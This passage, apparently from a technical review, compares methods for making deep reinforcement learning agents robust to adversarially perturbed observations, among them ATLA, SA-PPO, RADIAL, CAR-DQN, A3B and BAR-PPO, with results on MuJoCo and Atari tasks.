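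Nakanishi and colleagues nevertheless combined a SAC agent, which reuses its data, with a PPO adversary, which learns only from fresh data. These are their results on HalfCheetah:

| Method | Environment steps | Clean return | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5 million | 5,917 | −128 |
| ATLA with a penalty | 10 million | 5,082 | 3,504 |
| PA-ATLA with a penalty | 10 million | 5,137 | 3,235 |
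| SAC | 1 million | 10,985 | −51 |
| SAC with a penalty | 1 million | 6,350 | 2,026 |
| SAC with a penalty and a learned adversary | 6 million | 7,487 | 1,823 |

For SAC, the learned adversary took five million more steps and left the agent slightly less robust than the penalty alone. The penalty alone also did better on Walker2d (5,180 against 1,343) and Ant (68 against −354), and the learned adversary helped only on Hopper (3,198 against 2,947). Nakanishi and colleagues suspect the cause is the difficulty of finding an equilibrium between the agent and the adversary, which Behzadan and Munir had pointed out.

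Training also takes more computing time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) timed each method over 2 million steps on HalfCheetah. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA 3.9 times. About three quarters of PA-ATLA's extra time was spent collecting experience, presumably because it computes a gradient attack at every step.

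### Attackers the agent has not met

Vinitsky and colleagues expected most agents to overfit to a single training opponent. In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding random noise to the observations of agents trained with three methods. The PA-ATLA agents had faced a learned adversary in training, while agents trained with WocaR-RL and the team's own RAD-PPO had faced no attacker.

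| Task | Method | Clean return | Return under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,564 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,136 | 3,242 |
| Hopper | RAD-PPO | 3,473 | 3,415 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 3,414 |
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 3,993 | 4,128 |
| HalfCheetah | RAD-PPO | 4,426 | 4,387 |

Although the PA-ATLA agents had trained against a much stronger attack, random noise cut their return by 55% on Hopper and 46% on HalfCheetah, while the other agents lost almost nothing.

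Nakanishi and colleagues got a very different result on HalfCheetah, where random noise at the same budget of 0.15 lowered their PA-ATLA agent's score by only 2%, from 5,137 to 5,022. Belaire and colleagues also used 0.15 on Hopper, twice the usual budget for that task, which may explain part of the loss there but not the disagreement on HalfCheetah. The penalty that Nakanishi and colleagues added to PA-ATLA may be one reason for the disagreement. However, their ATLA agent for Walker2d had no penalty and lost nothing to noise, though at a budget of only 0.05. Agents can evidently overfit to their training adversary, but it is not clear that they usually do.

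Belaire and colleagues propose to train for low regret instead. They define regret as the return that a policy $\pi$ loses when an attacker $\nu$ chooses its observations:

$$\delta^{\pi,\nu}(z) = V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\nu}(z)$$

Here $z$ is what the agent observes, $V^{\pi}$ is its expected return if nobody is attacking, and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is its expected return under attack. The ideal policy would have the smallest possible regret against its worst attacker, but there can be infinitely many attackers to check. The team therefore adds up a simpler quantity, one step at a time:

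$$\delta(z_t) = R(z_t, a_t) - \min_{s \in B(z_t)} R(s, a_t) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z_{t+1})\big]$$

The difference between the first two terms is the reward the agent stands to lose at this step if the true state is the worst one within the budget rather than $z_t$. A policy that keeps the total low avoids situations where a small observation error could cause a large loss of reward. A self-driving car, for example, would leave more room around other vehicles in case it has misjudged a distance.

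On a simulated highway, the team attacked a few well-chosen frames. Without an attack, every method scored about 22 points. Under attack, RADIAL, an agent trained with a robustness penalty, changed its action only 5% of the time, yet its score fell to about 4. RAD-PPO changed its action 10% of the time and scored 18. RAD-CHT, a version trained against a range of generated attackers, changed its action 60% of the time and still scored 20. This is only one task, but it suggests that a defender can exploit the fact that many changed actions do little harm.

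The simpler quantity follows the path the agent would take without an attacker, so it misses errors that build on one another. It also requires the rewards of nearby states that the agent has not visited. A later method by Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham learns a model of those rewards, but Andam and colleagues found that it had not converged after 2 million training steps.

Agents trained to withstand the worst attack often get lower returns when there is no attack, as happened with HalfCheetah. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by training several policies and having the agent choose among them after deployment. The agent draws a policy at random at the start of each episode, then adjusts the chance of drawing it again according to the return, using a standard algorithm for repeated choices against an opponent. Over time, it mostly uses policies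 with high clean returns if nobody attacks, and more cautious ones under a strong attack.

Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can efficiently match the best of all possible policies in this way. This holds even if the attacker's only choice in each state is between the true observation and one false one. With a fixed set of $K$ policies, though, the average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy in hindsight, is at most

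$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \log K}{T}} + \text{gap}$$

where $T$ is the number of episodes, each has $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the gap is the most that any policy outside the set could add against any attacker. With five policies and 1,000 steps per episode, the first term is about 567 after 100 episodes, out of a possible return of 1,000. After 10,000 episodes it is 57. The guarantee therefore means little until the agent has played thousands of episodes, though it may adapt faster in practice.

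A smaller set of policies lowers the first term but can widen the gap. Liu and colleagues therefore search for new policies during training but leave out any that a mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. Some problems still need a large set. The team reports better returns than earlier methods on MuJoCo tasks, with and without attacks.

The approach assumes that the agent learns its return after each episode, information that the agent in Kaplowitz and colleagues' model lacked. It also assumes that bad episodes are acceptable while the agent adapts, which is reasonable for a program that plays video games but much less so for a car.

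### Attacks that leave nothing to learn from

Behzadan and Munir's agents failed to recover when nearly every observation was false. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain how a strong attack can ruin training, using the example of an agent that comes to a narrow bridge. If another route is only slightly worse, attacks near the bridge usefully teach the agent to take that route. But if the bridge is the only way to the goal, and the attacker can hide everything while the agent is on it, the agent will never learn to cross, because it never receives the reward on the other side and so can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

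A weaker attack throughout would solve this, but it would also teach the agent little in places where it could cope with more. Schott and colleagues instead vary the strength of the attack from state to state. They permit an attack $\xi$ only if it leaves the agent a fixed share $\alpha$ of what the strongest attack would take away:

$$Q^{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

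Each $Q$ is the return that the best possible policy could still earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The three values assume the permitted attack, the strongest attack, and no attack. If the return is 20 under the strongest attack and 100 with no attack, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the best possible policy must still be able to earn at least 68 under the permitted attack.

The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, it switches to a safer action if the return it gains under the strongest attack is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the clean return it loses. With $\alpha = 0.6$ that ratio is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points of clean return has to gain more than 15 under attack. If the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere, no detour helps, and the agent keeps to its original route. It can then learn to recover from false observations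 but not to avoid dangerous places.

Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a large task, so the team trains another network to estimate the return at each attack strength. A gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation. The program then tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that the agent should be able to withstand. It draws the actual strength at random, so that most attacks stay below that limit.

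Schott and colleagues took a trained SAC agent for HalfCheetah and trained it under attack for another 30 million steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward than agents trained with fixed or random attack strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. The agents trained at a fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength, which is better evidence of overfitting than the conflicting results on random noise.

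The results come from one task with three training runs per setting, and the test used gradient attacks, not learned adversaries. The 30 million steps, added to the agent's original training, are three times what Nakanishi and colleagues used for ATLA on HalfCheetah.

### Estimating the worst case without training an attacker

Several methods try to get the benefit of a learned adversary without having one. In 2022 Liang and colleagues proposed WocaR-RL, which trains an additional network to estimate the agent's worst-case return. Andam and colleagues describe how it works. The program first computes limits on how far the policy's output can move if the observation changes within the budget. In that range, it searches for the action with the lowest estimated worst-case return. The target for the new network is the reward just received plus this discounted estimate for the next state $s'$:

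$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions an attacker could make the agent take, and $\underline{Q}$ is the worst-case estimate. The policy then learns to favor actions with high worst-case values. This training uses experience that the agent collects anyway.

WocaR-RL therefore saves environment steps, but its results have been uneven. Nakanishi and colleagues trained it for only 2 million steps on Walker2d, and its lowest return under attack, 3,791, was the highest of any PPO method they tested there. On HalfCheetah its lowest return was 1,566, less than half of ATLA's 3,504, and on Ant it was −637, below ordinary PPO's −404. WocaR-RL also took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO in Andam and colleagues' timings, the same as ATLA, so it does not save much computing time.

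Nakanishi and colleagues found a way to do this with SAC without a separate adversary. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's expected return is the agent's with the sign reversed, so the agent's own value estimates can be used to find the false observation that would hurt it most. In one version of their method, VALT, a gradient search finds that observation. The agent sees it some of the time and a random one within the budget the rest of the time.

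With 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, this version's lowest attacked return was 4,647, well above what ATLA reached with ten times as many steps, but its clean return was 6,027, 45% less than ordinary SAC earned. On Ant, neither version of VALT did as well under attack as PPO with only a penalty, which reached 3,196. Training one version entirely on attacked observations also failed on Ant because the agent became too pessimistic, so the team attacked about half of them. On HalfCheetah, the agent could learn with every observation attacked. The share of observations that can be attacked during training thus seems to depend on the task, and Behzadan and Munir's range of 20% to 40% is not a general rule.

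Andam and colleagues do without both the adversary and the additional network. Their method, adversarial importance sampling, reuses episodes that the agent recorded without an attacker and asks how likely each would have been under attack. It starts from the same limits on the policy's output as WocaR-RL. From these it constructs a worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which makes good actions as unlikely as the budget allows and bad ones as likely. The weight of an episode is the product of the probability ratios of its actions:

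$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the episode. The weighted average of the returns estimates the agent's return under attack. Training can raise this estimate directly or reduce its gap from the clean return.

The product causes problems in long episodes. If an attack makes each chosen action 10% less likely, an episode of ten steps gets a weight of 0.35, but one of 100 steps gets about 0.00003 and contributes almost nothing to the estimate. A few episodes with large weights can dominate it. Andam and colleagues limit this problem by working with short stretches of each episode, raising the attack budget gradually during training, and using forms of the average that vary less. With batch sizes similar to those of the other methods, training took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO.

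They then attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries, where earlier studies had typically used 30 to 200. These are the lowest attacked returns:

| Task | Adversarial importance sampling | Penalty alone | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,111 | 3,796 | 343 | 1,934 | −89 |
| Hopper | 1,569 | 1,129 | 869 | 615 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,155 | 401 | 222 | 1,624 | 185 |

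ATLA and WocaR-RL perform far worse here than in earlier papers. The larger number of adversaries may be part of the reason, but the agents were also different. Andam and colleagues reimplemented the methods, trained each for 2 million steps using networks without memory, and left out the penalty that earlier work had added to ATLA and WocaR-RL. The low scores suggest that much of the robustness once credited to learned adversaries and worst-case estimates came from the penalty.

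The new method's lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. RADIAL reached 4,028 on HalfCheetah, only 83 less than the new method, and returns vary by several hundred from episode to episode. On Hopper, the new method's clean return was 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the agent trained with only the penalty. On Walker2d, the new method did better against the most damaging 2% of adversaries, but the penalty alone did better when Andam and colleagues averaged over a larger share of them.

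## Penalties for changing the action under small perturbations

In several of the comparisons above, agents that trained with a penalty and no adversary did as well under attack as agents that trained against one, or better. The penalty is an extra term in the training loss. It grows when a small change to the observation changes the policy's output, so training pushes the network towards similar outputs for similar inputs. In general form, the training loss becomes

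$$L(\theta) + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had already used similar terms with classifiers, both to prevent overfitting and to improve robustness.

The penalty also needs no label for the correct action, because it compares the policy's output on an altered observation with its output on the true one. But if the policy's original choice is bad, the penalty still discourages changing it when the observation is altered.

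### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. An agent under attack behaves like an unattacked agent with a different policy, one that uses the action probabilities $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$ in state $s$. Achiam and colleagues had already shown that two policies with similar action probabilities must earn similar returns. Applying their result to the attacked and unattacked policies gives

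$$\max_s \big\{V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

Here $V$ is the value without an attacker, $\tilde{V}$ is the value under the worst attack, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. If an attack changes the probability of "up" from 70% to 60% and the probability of "down" from 30% to 40%, the distance is 0.1.

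The constant $\alpha$ grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. These are its values when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Highest possible return | Constant $\alpha$ | Largest shift in action probabilities for a useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 182 | 5.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,802 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998,002 | 0.05% |

From each row to the next, the highest return grows by a factor of 10 and the constant by a factor of about 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shift of 1% gives a bound of 198, which is useless because the agent can lose at most 100.

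The bound is loose, but the actual loss in return can also grow sharply as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff and earns 1 per step until it falls, after which it earns nothing. Without an attacker it never steps off, but an attacker can raise the chance of stepping off to 1% per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's expected return falls from 10 to 9.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls from 100 to about 50, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ from 1,000 to about 90. For a classifier, the same 1% shift would lower expected accuracy by at most one percentage point.

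Training also cannot enforce the condition in the theorem. The bound depends on the worst of all possible states, but the penalty sums over only the states the agent visits. For DQN, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1, so a single state where an attack changes the action makes the bound useless. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it gives little assurance about the trained agent.

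### The penalties for PPO and DQN

For simulated robots, a PPO policy outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Total variation is hard to compute here, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which limits total variation from above. The penalty, SA-PPO, works out as

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

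For a single joint with noise of standard deviation 0.5, an attack that moves the average action by 0.2 adds 0.08 to the penalty, and one that moves it by 0.4 adds 0.32.

Finding the worst observation $\hat{s}$ is itself a problem. Gradient steps cannot start from the true observation, because the difference is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to each step. The search may still miss the worst observation, and then the penalty is too small.

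Their other method, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on the change. The simplest technique of this kind passes a range for each input through the network, layer by layer. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges tend to become too wide because the calculation does not track which numbers depend on the same input. For example, subtracting a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself always gives 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A penalty based on such limits covers every attack within the budget, but it also penalizes some changes that no attack could cause.

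The DQN version, SA-DQN, compares Q-values. Let $a^*$ be the agent's preferred action on the true frame. The penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

The penalty falls until the agent's chosen action $a^*$ leads every other action by at least a small margin $c$ on every permitted frame. It is almost the same as a robust loss for a classifier, with $a^*$ as the correct label.

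### Results for SA-PPO and SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO under five attacks. The table gives clean return, then the lowest attacked return:

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO, noisy gradient steps | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

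Each entry describes a single agent, but the team also trained at least 15 agents per method and task. Most of the SA-PPO agents did better under attack than the ordinary ones. On Humanoid, whose observations contain 376 numbers, the penalty even raised clean return by about a quarter.

Two of the five attacks were new. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that most changes the action distribution, the same change that the penalty keeps small. The robust Sarsa attack first learns the Q-values of the agent's policy, then searches for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest value. The Hopper agent trained with convex relaxation scored 3,704 without an attack, 3,443 under MAD and 1,236 under robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, the scores were 4,343 under MAD and 2,168 under robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa cannot change the action more than the maximum that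 MAD searches for, so it did more damage because its changes led to worse actions.

In Atari games, attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level (1/255) made ordinary DQN lose every point in Pong and score 0 in Freeway. SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored about the same with and without an attack in all four games tested. Its clean return was modestly lower than ordinary DQN's, at 30 versus 34 in Freeway and 1,235 versus 1,308 in BankHeist. SA-DQN with gradient steps matched ordinary DQN's clean return in Freeway, but attacks reduced its return to 23.7 there and from 34,032 to 20,402 in RoadRunner.

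### RADIAL and the size of the mistake

SA-DQN treats all changes of action alike. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed a method called RADIAL that also considers how much worse the new action is. Its loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For DQN, the adversarial loss at each step is

$$\sum_y \underbrace{\max\big(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big)}_{\text{gap}} \cdot \underbrace{\max\big(0, \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \eta\big)}_{\text{overlap}}$$

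Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ is any other action, and $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ are the upper and lower limits on the Q-values within the budget. The margin $\eta$ is half the gap.

Suppose that in Pong "up" has a Q-value of 10, "down" 9.8 and "stay" 4, and that an attack might move each by up to 2. "Down" could rise to 11.8 while "up" falls to 8, so with the margin of 0.1 the overlap is 3.9. Multiplying this by the gap of 0.2 between their original Q-values adds 0.78 to the loss. "Stay" can rise only to 6, still below 8, but with a margin of 3 its overlap is 1. Multiplying this by its gap of 6 adds 6 to the loss. Training therefore concentrates on preventing a switch to "stay", which is the worse mistake.

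Oikarinen and colleagues also tried minimizing an upper bound on the whole loss, but the overlap version did better on Atari. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on the overlap version for the same reason. The overlap version does not work for robots, whose actions are continuous, so RADIAL-PPO minimizes the upper bound instead. Doing so raises the lowest probability an attack could give to actions that turned out better than expected, and lowers the highest probability it could give to actions that turned out worse.

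All the defended agents in this table trained with a budget of 1/255:

| Game | Method | Clean return | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 3/255 | Attacked, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
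| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL and SA-DQN perform similarly at the training budget. RADIAL does better mainly at larger budgets and in training time, taking 17 hours against SA-DQN's 35. In Pong, the team could prove that no attack of 1/255 would change any of SA-DQN's actions, but could prove this for only 89% of RADIAL's. Yet at 5/255 SA-DQN lost nearly every point and RADIAL lost none, so the share of protected actions predicts return poorly.

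The attack in this table, PGD, tries only to change the agent's preferred action, regardless of how bad the new action is. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a harsher measure, greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the program lists every action that the limits cannot rule out and makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. In RoadRunner, RADIAL still scored 45,770 at a budget of 1/255, while SA-DQN scored 0.

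An A3C agent with no defense scored 1,103 in BankHeist under PGD at 1/255 and 0.5 by the harsher measure. The limits used in that measure are very loose for networks without robust training, so 0.5 probably exaggerates the danger, though 1,103 may understate it. Not every undefended agent collapses as ordinary DQN did. The team attributes A3C's resistance to PGD partly to a slightly different network and partly to the randomness in its training.

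On robot tasks, Oikarinen and colleagues reported results only for the MAD attack. On Hopper, at twice the usual budget, RADIAL-PPO scored 2,499 and SA-PPO scored 2,248. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO beat both defenses at budgets up to half the usual one, scoring 5,179 against 4,480 for RADIAL-PPO. Because MAD and robust Sarsa affected SA-PPO so differently, these results are weak evidence of how the defenses would perform against attacks that aim to reduce return.

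### Why small changes in action are not always the right goal

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that a penalty makes successful attacks rarer but no less harmful. They also doubt that any agent with high-dimensional observations can act the same way on all similar observations. On a simulated highway, RADIAL had the highest return of the methods they compared when there was no attack, 28.6, but scored only 2.4 under the MAD attack. Ordinary PPO scored 13.6 under the same attack, although its results varied widely.

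Some tasks also require the action to change sharply with position. For example, a car approaching a barrier that it can pass on either side should steer left (−1) if it is left of the center line and right (+1) if it is right of the line. If an attacker can shift the car's apparent position by 10 cm, and a penalty limits the resulting change in steering to 0.2, the steering needs at least a meter of road width to go from −1 to +1. In the middle of that meter, the car drives almost straight at the barrier.

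RADIAL-DQN's weighting would avoid this problem. On the center line, left and right are equally good, so the gap between their Q-values is zero and RADIAL would permit a sharp switch. But the Q-values assume that nobody interferes with later decisions. If an attacker keeps reversing the choice, the car swerves left and right and still hits the barrier. Judging each change on its own therefore misses the harm that several changes do together.

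### Reducing the largest error in the Q-values

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that robustness need not conflict with good play. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal under attack, under the earlier assumption that every permitted observation has the same optimal action as the true state.

The assumption that states within the perturbation budget of each other share an optimal action is strong, because it implies that any two states connected by a chain of such small steps also share one. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so such chains may connect almost all its states, and one action would then have to be optimal nearly everywhere. The assumption is more plausible for Atari, where moving an object by one pixel usually changes some pixel values by far more than one grey level.

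Li and colleagues reply that the exceptions lie close to ties between actions or to rare jumps in the Q-values, and that these states make up very little of the state space in complex tasks. However, an agent may still visit them often. The car in the example reaches a tie between actions whenever it approaches the barrier near the center line.

If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, why are ordinary DQN agents so fragile? Li and colleagues' answer concerns how training measures error. DQN learns by reducing the Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state:

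$$\Big| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \Big|$$

Ordinary training reduces the average of this error, but an attacker can look for the states where it is largest. Suppose states are numbers from 0 to 1, the attacker's budget is 0.01, and the Q-values are perfect except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide, where the error is 1 and the agent acts wrongly. The average error is 0.001, and the agent acts correctly in 99.9% of states. Yet every state lies within the budget of a bad interval, so an attacker can always cause a mistake.

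Li and colleagues prove that such Q-values can exist in some task however small the average error is. If the largest error in that task is small enough, attacks can succeed only in a small share of states, roughly $2\epsilon$. This explains how an agent could play well and still be fragile, but it does not establish that trained networks have this pattern of errors. They also show that a small maximum Bellman error ensures a small maximum error in the Q-values, while a small average Bellman error does not.

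For each step, their method, CAR-DQN, finds the observation within the budget that makes the error largest, then gives more weight to the steps with larger errors. If three steps have worst errors of 1, 2 and 3, the standard setting gives them weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$ is always computed from true states, because the environment provides no rewards or transitions for false ones. CAR-DQN therefore trains the network's outputs on altered observations towards an estimate of return, whereas SA-DQN trains them towards the agent's current choice of action.

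The gains were largest in RoadRunner, where, with gradient steps, CAR-DQN had a clean return of 49,700 and an attacked return of 43,286, while SA-DQN had 33,380 and 20,482. In BankHeist, with relaxation, CAR-DQN scored 1,348 under attack and RADIAL scored 1,342. All methods scored the maximum in Pong. These tests used gradient attacks at the training budget of 1/255, so they do not cover adversaries that plan ahead.

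Li and colleagues also varied the training loss. These are the attacked returns:

| Game | Average error, true observations | Average error, worst observations | Extra weight on steps with large errors, worst observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 20.7 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 27 | 1,316 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 36,760 | 48,230 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the worst observation at each step, which SA-DQN and RADIAL already do in different ways. The extra weight on steps with large errors helps most in RoadRunner, but training only on the worst step in each batch cut the return under attack there to 24,540. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the theory to methods that learn a policy directly.

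### Guessing the true state behind an observation

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham take a different approach, which is to ask what the true state might be. They define adversarial counterfactual error as $V(s_o) - U(b)$. The first term is the agent's expected return if the observation $s_o$ is true and nobody is attacking. The second is its expected return under attack, given a belief $b$ that assigns a probability to each possible true state. Since this is hard to compute, they train the agent to reduce a simpler sum:

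$$\delta(s_o, b) = R(s_o, a) - R(b, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o', b')\big]$$

$R(b, a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ over the states in the belief, and $s_o'$ and $b'$ are the next observation and belief. The regret method described earlier used the worst nearby state instead of this average. The average makes the agent less pessimistic, and the formula does not require the agent to act similarly in similar states.

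The team proves that $\delta$ differs from the true counterfactual error by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $K$ is the highest value of any state, and $\Xi$ limits the total variation distance between the next observations predicted from $s_o$ and those predicted from the belief. The horizon weakens this guarantee too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 100$ and $\Xi = 0.01$, the limit is 99, almost the whole return.

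The program forms the belief by considering the states within the attacker's budget of the observation and scoring each one by how attractive the observation would have been to an attacker there. In the more elaborate version, A3B, the score is the change in action that the observation causes in that state, divided by the change that the strongest attack found by PGD would cause. Suppose the observation causes 90% as much change as the PGD attack in one candidate state and 10% as much in another. Their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which become probabilities of 69% and 31% after exponentiation and normalization.

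These beliefs are fairly crude. If PGD finds the strongest attack, scores lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. The observed state gets the lowest possible score, because showing the agent its true state would not change its action. The agent therefore rates the observed state as least likely to be the true one, even when nobody is attacking. The beliefs also still depend on measuring an attack's strength by how much it changes the action, which Belaire and colleagues list as a limitation.

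Even so, the method did well in their tests. On the highway, A3B scored 23.8 without an attack and 23.2 under MAD. The team then trained a learned adversary for 500 episodes against each finished agent on four robot tasks:

| Task | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,441 | 4,148 | 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 3,703 | 3,895 | 4,931 |
| Hopper | 2,288 | 2,387 | 2,580 |
| Ant | 2,567 | 2,779 | 3,205 |

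Liu and colleagues' agents scored higher than A3B on every task except HalfCheetah, but they adapt over hundreds of episodes after deployment, which A3B does not need. However, Andam and colleagues had trouble getting A3B to converge, so others may find its results hard to reproduce.

### The trade-off between clean and attacked return

Penalties sometimes lower clean return, as in Freeway, and sometimes raise it, as on Humanoid. The effect can also depend on which levels are used for testing. Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of three games in ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels, and tested them on the full range of levels. In CoinRun, RADIAL lowered the clean return on the training levels from 8.31 to 7.12, but in the full test it scored 6.66 against 6.65 for ordinary PPO. Fruitbot showed the same pattern. In Jumper, RADIAL lost 24% on the training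 levels and 9% in the full test. The agents apparently lost some skill that applied only to familiar levels.

If Li and colleagues' assumption holds, robustness should not lower the return of an agent that learns the optimal policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* explains why it may still do so in practice. PPO and similar methods can stop at a policy that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists. The paper proves that training against the strongest attacker also leads to such policies, under assumptions about how smoothly the returns vary.

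According to the team, the strongest attacker creates more points where training can get stuck at a poor policy. This attacker sharply lowers the scores of fragile policies, which may lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so training would have to pass through those low scores to reach the better policy. In a small example with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a robust policy with a low return.

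The team's remedy, BAR-PPO, trains against an attacker that causes the largest change in the action distribution, the same target as in SA-PPO's penalty. SA-PPO penalizes that change directly, whereas BAR-PPO tries to earn a high return despite it, and also keeps the ordinary PPO objective. The table shows clean return, then the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 agents:

| Task | PPO | Strongest attacker in training | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | BAR-PPO |
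|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduced clean return by 32% to 72%. SA-PPO reduced it by at most about 5%, and improved it on Hopper and Walker2d. BAR-PPO had the highest return under attack on every task and reduced clean return by at most 7%, though on Hopper its return under attack was only 54 points higher than SA-PPO's.

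The paper's theory only partly supports BAR-PPO's choice of attacker. It proves that if an attacker uses gradient steps to lower the return, and this changes the action distribution only slightly, the damage is at least proportional to that change. This does not mean that the largest change in action does the most damage, and the contrast between MAD and robust Sarsa suggests that it often doesn't.

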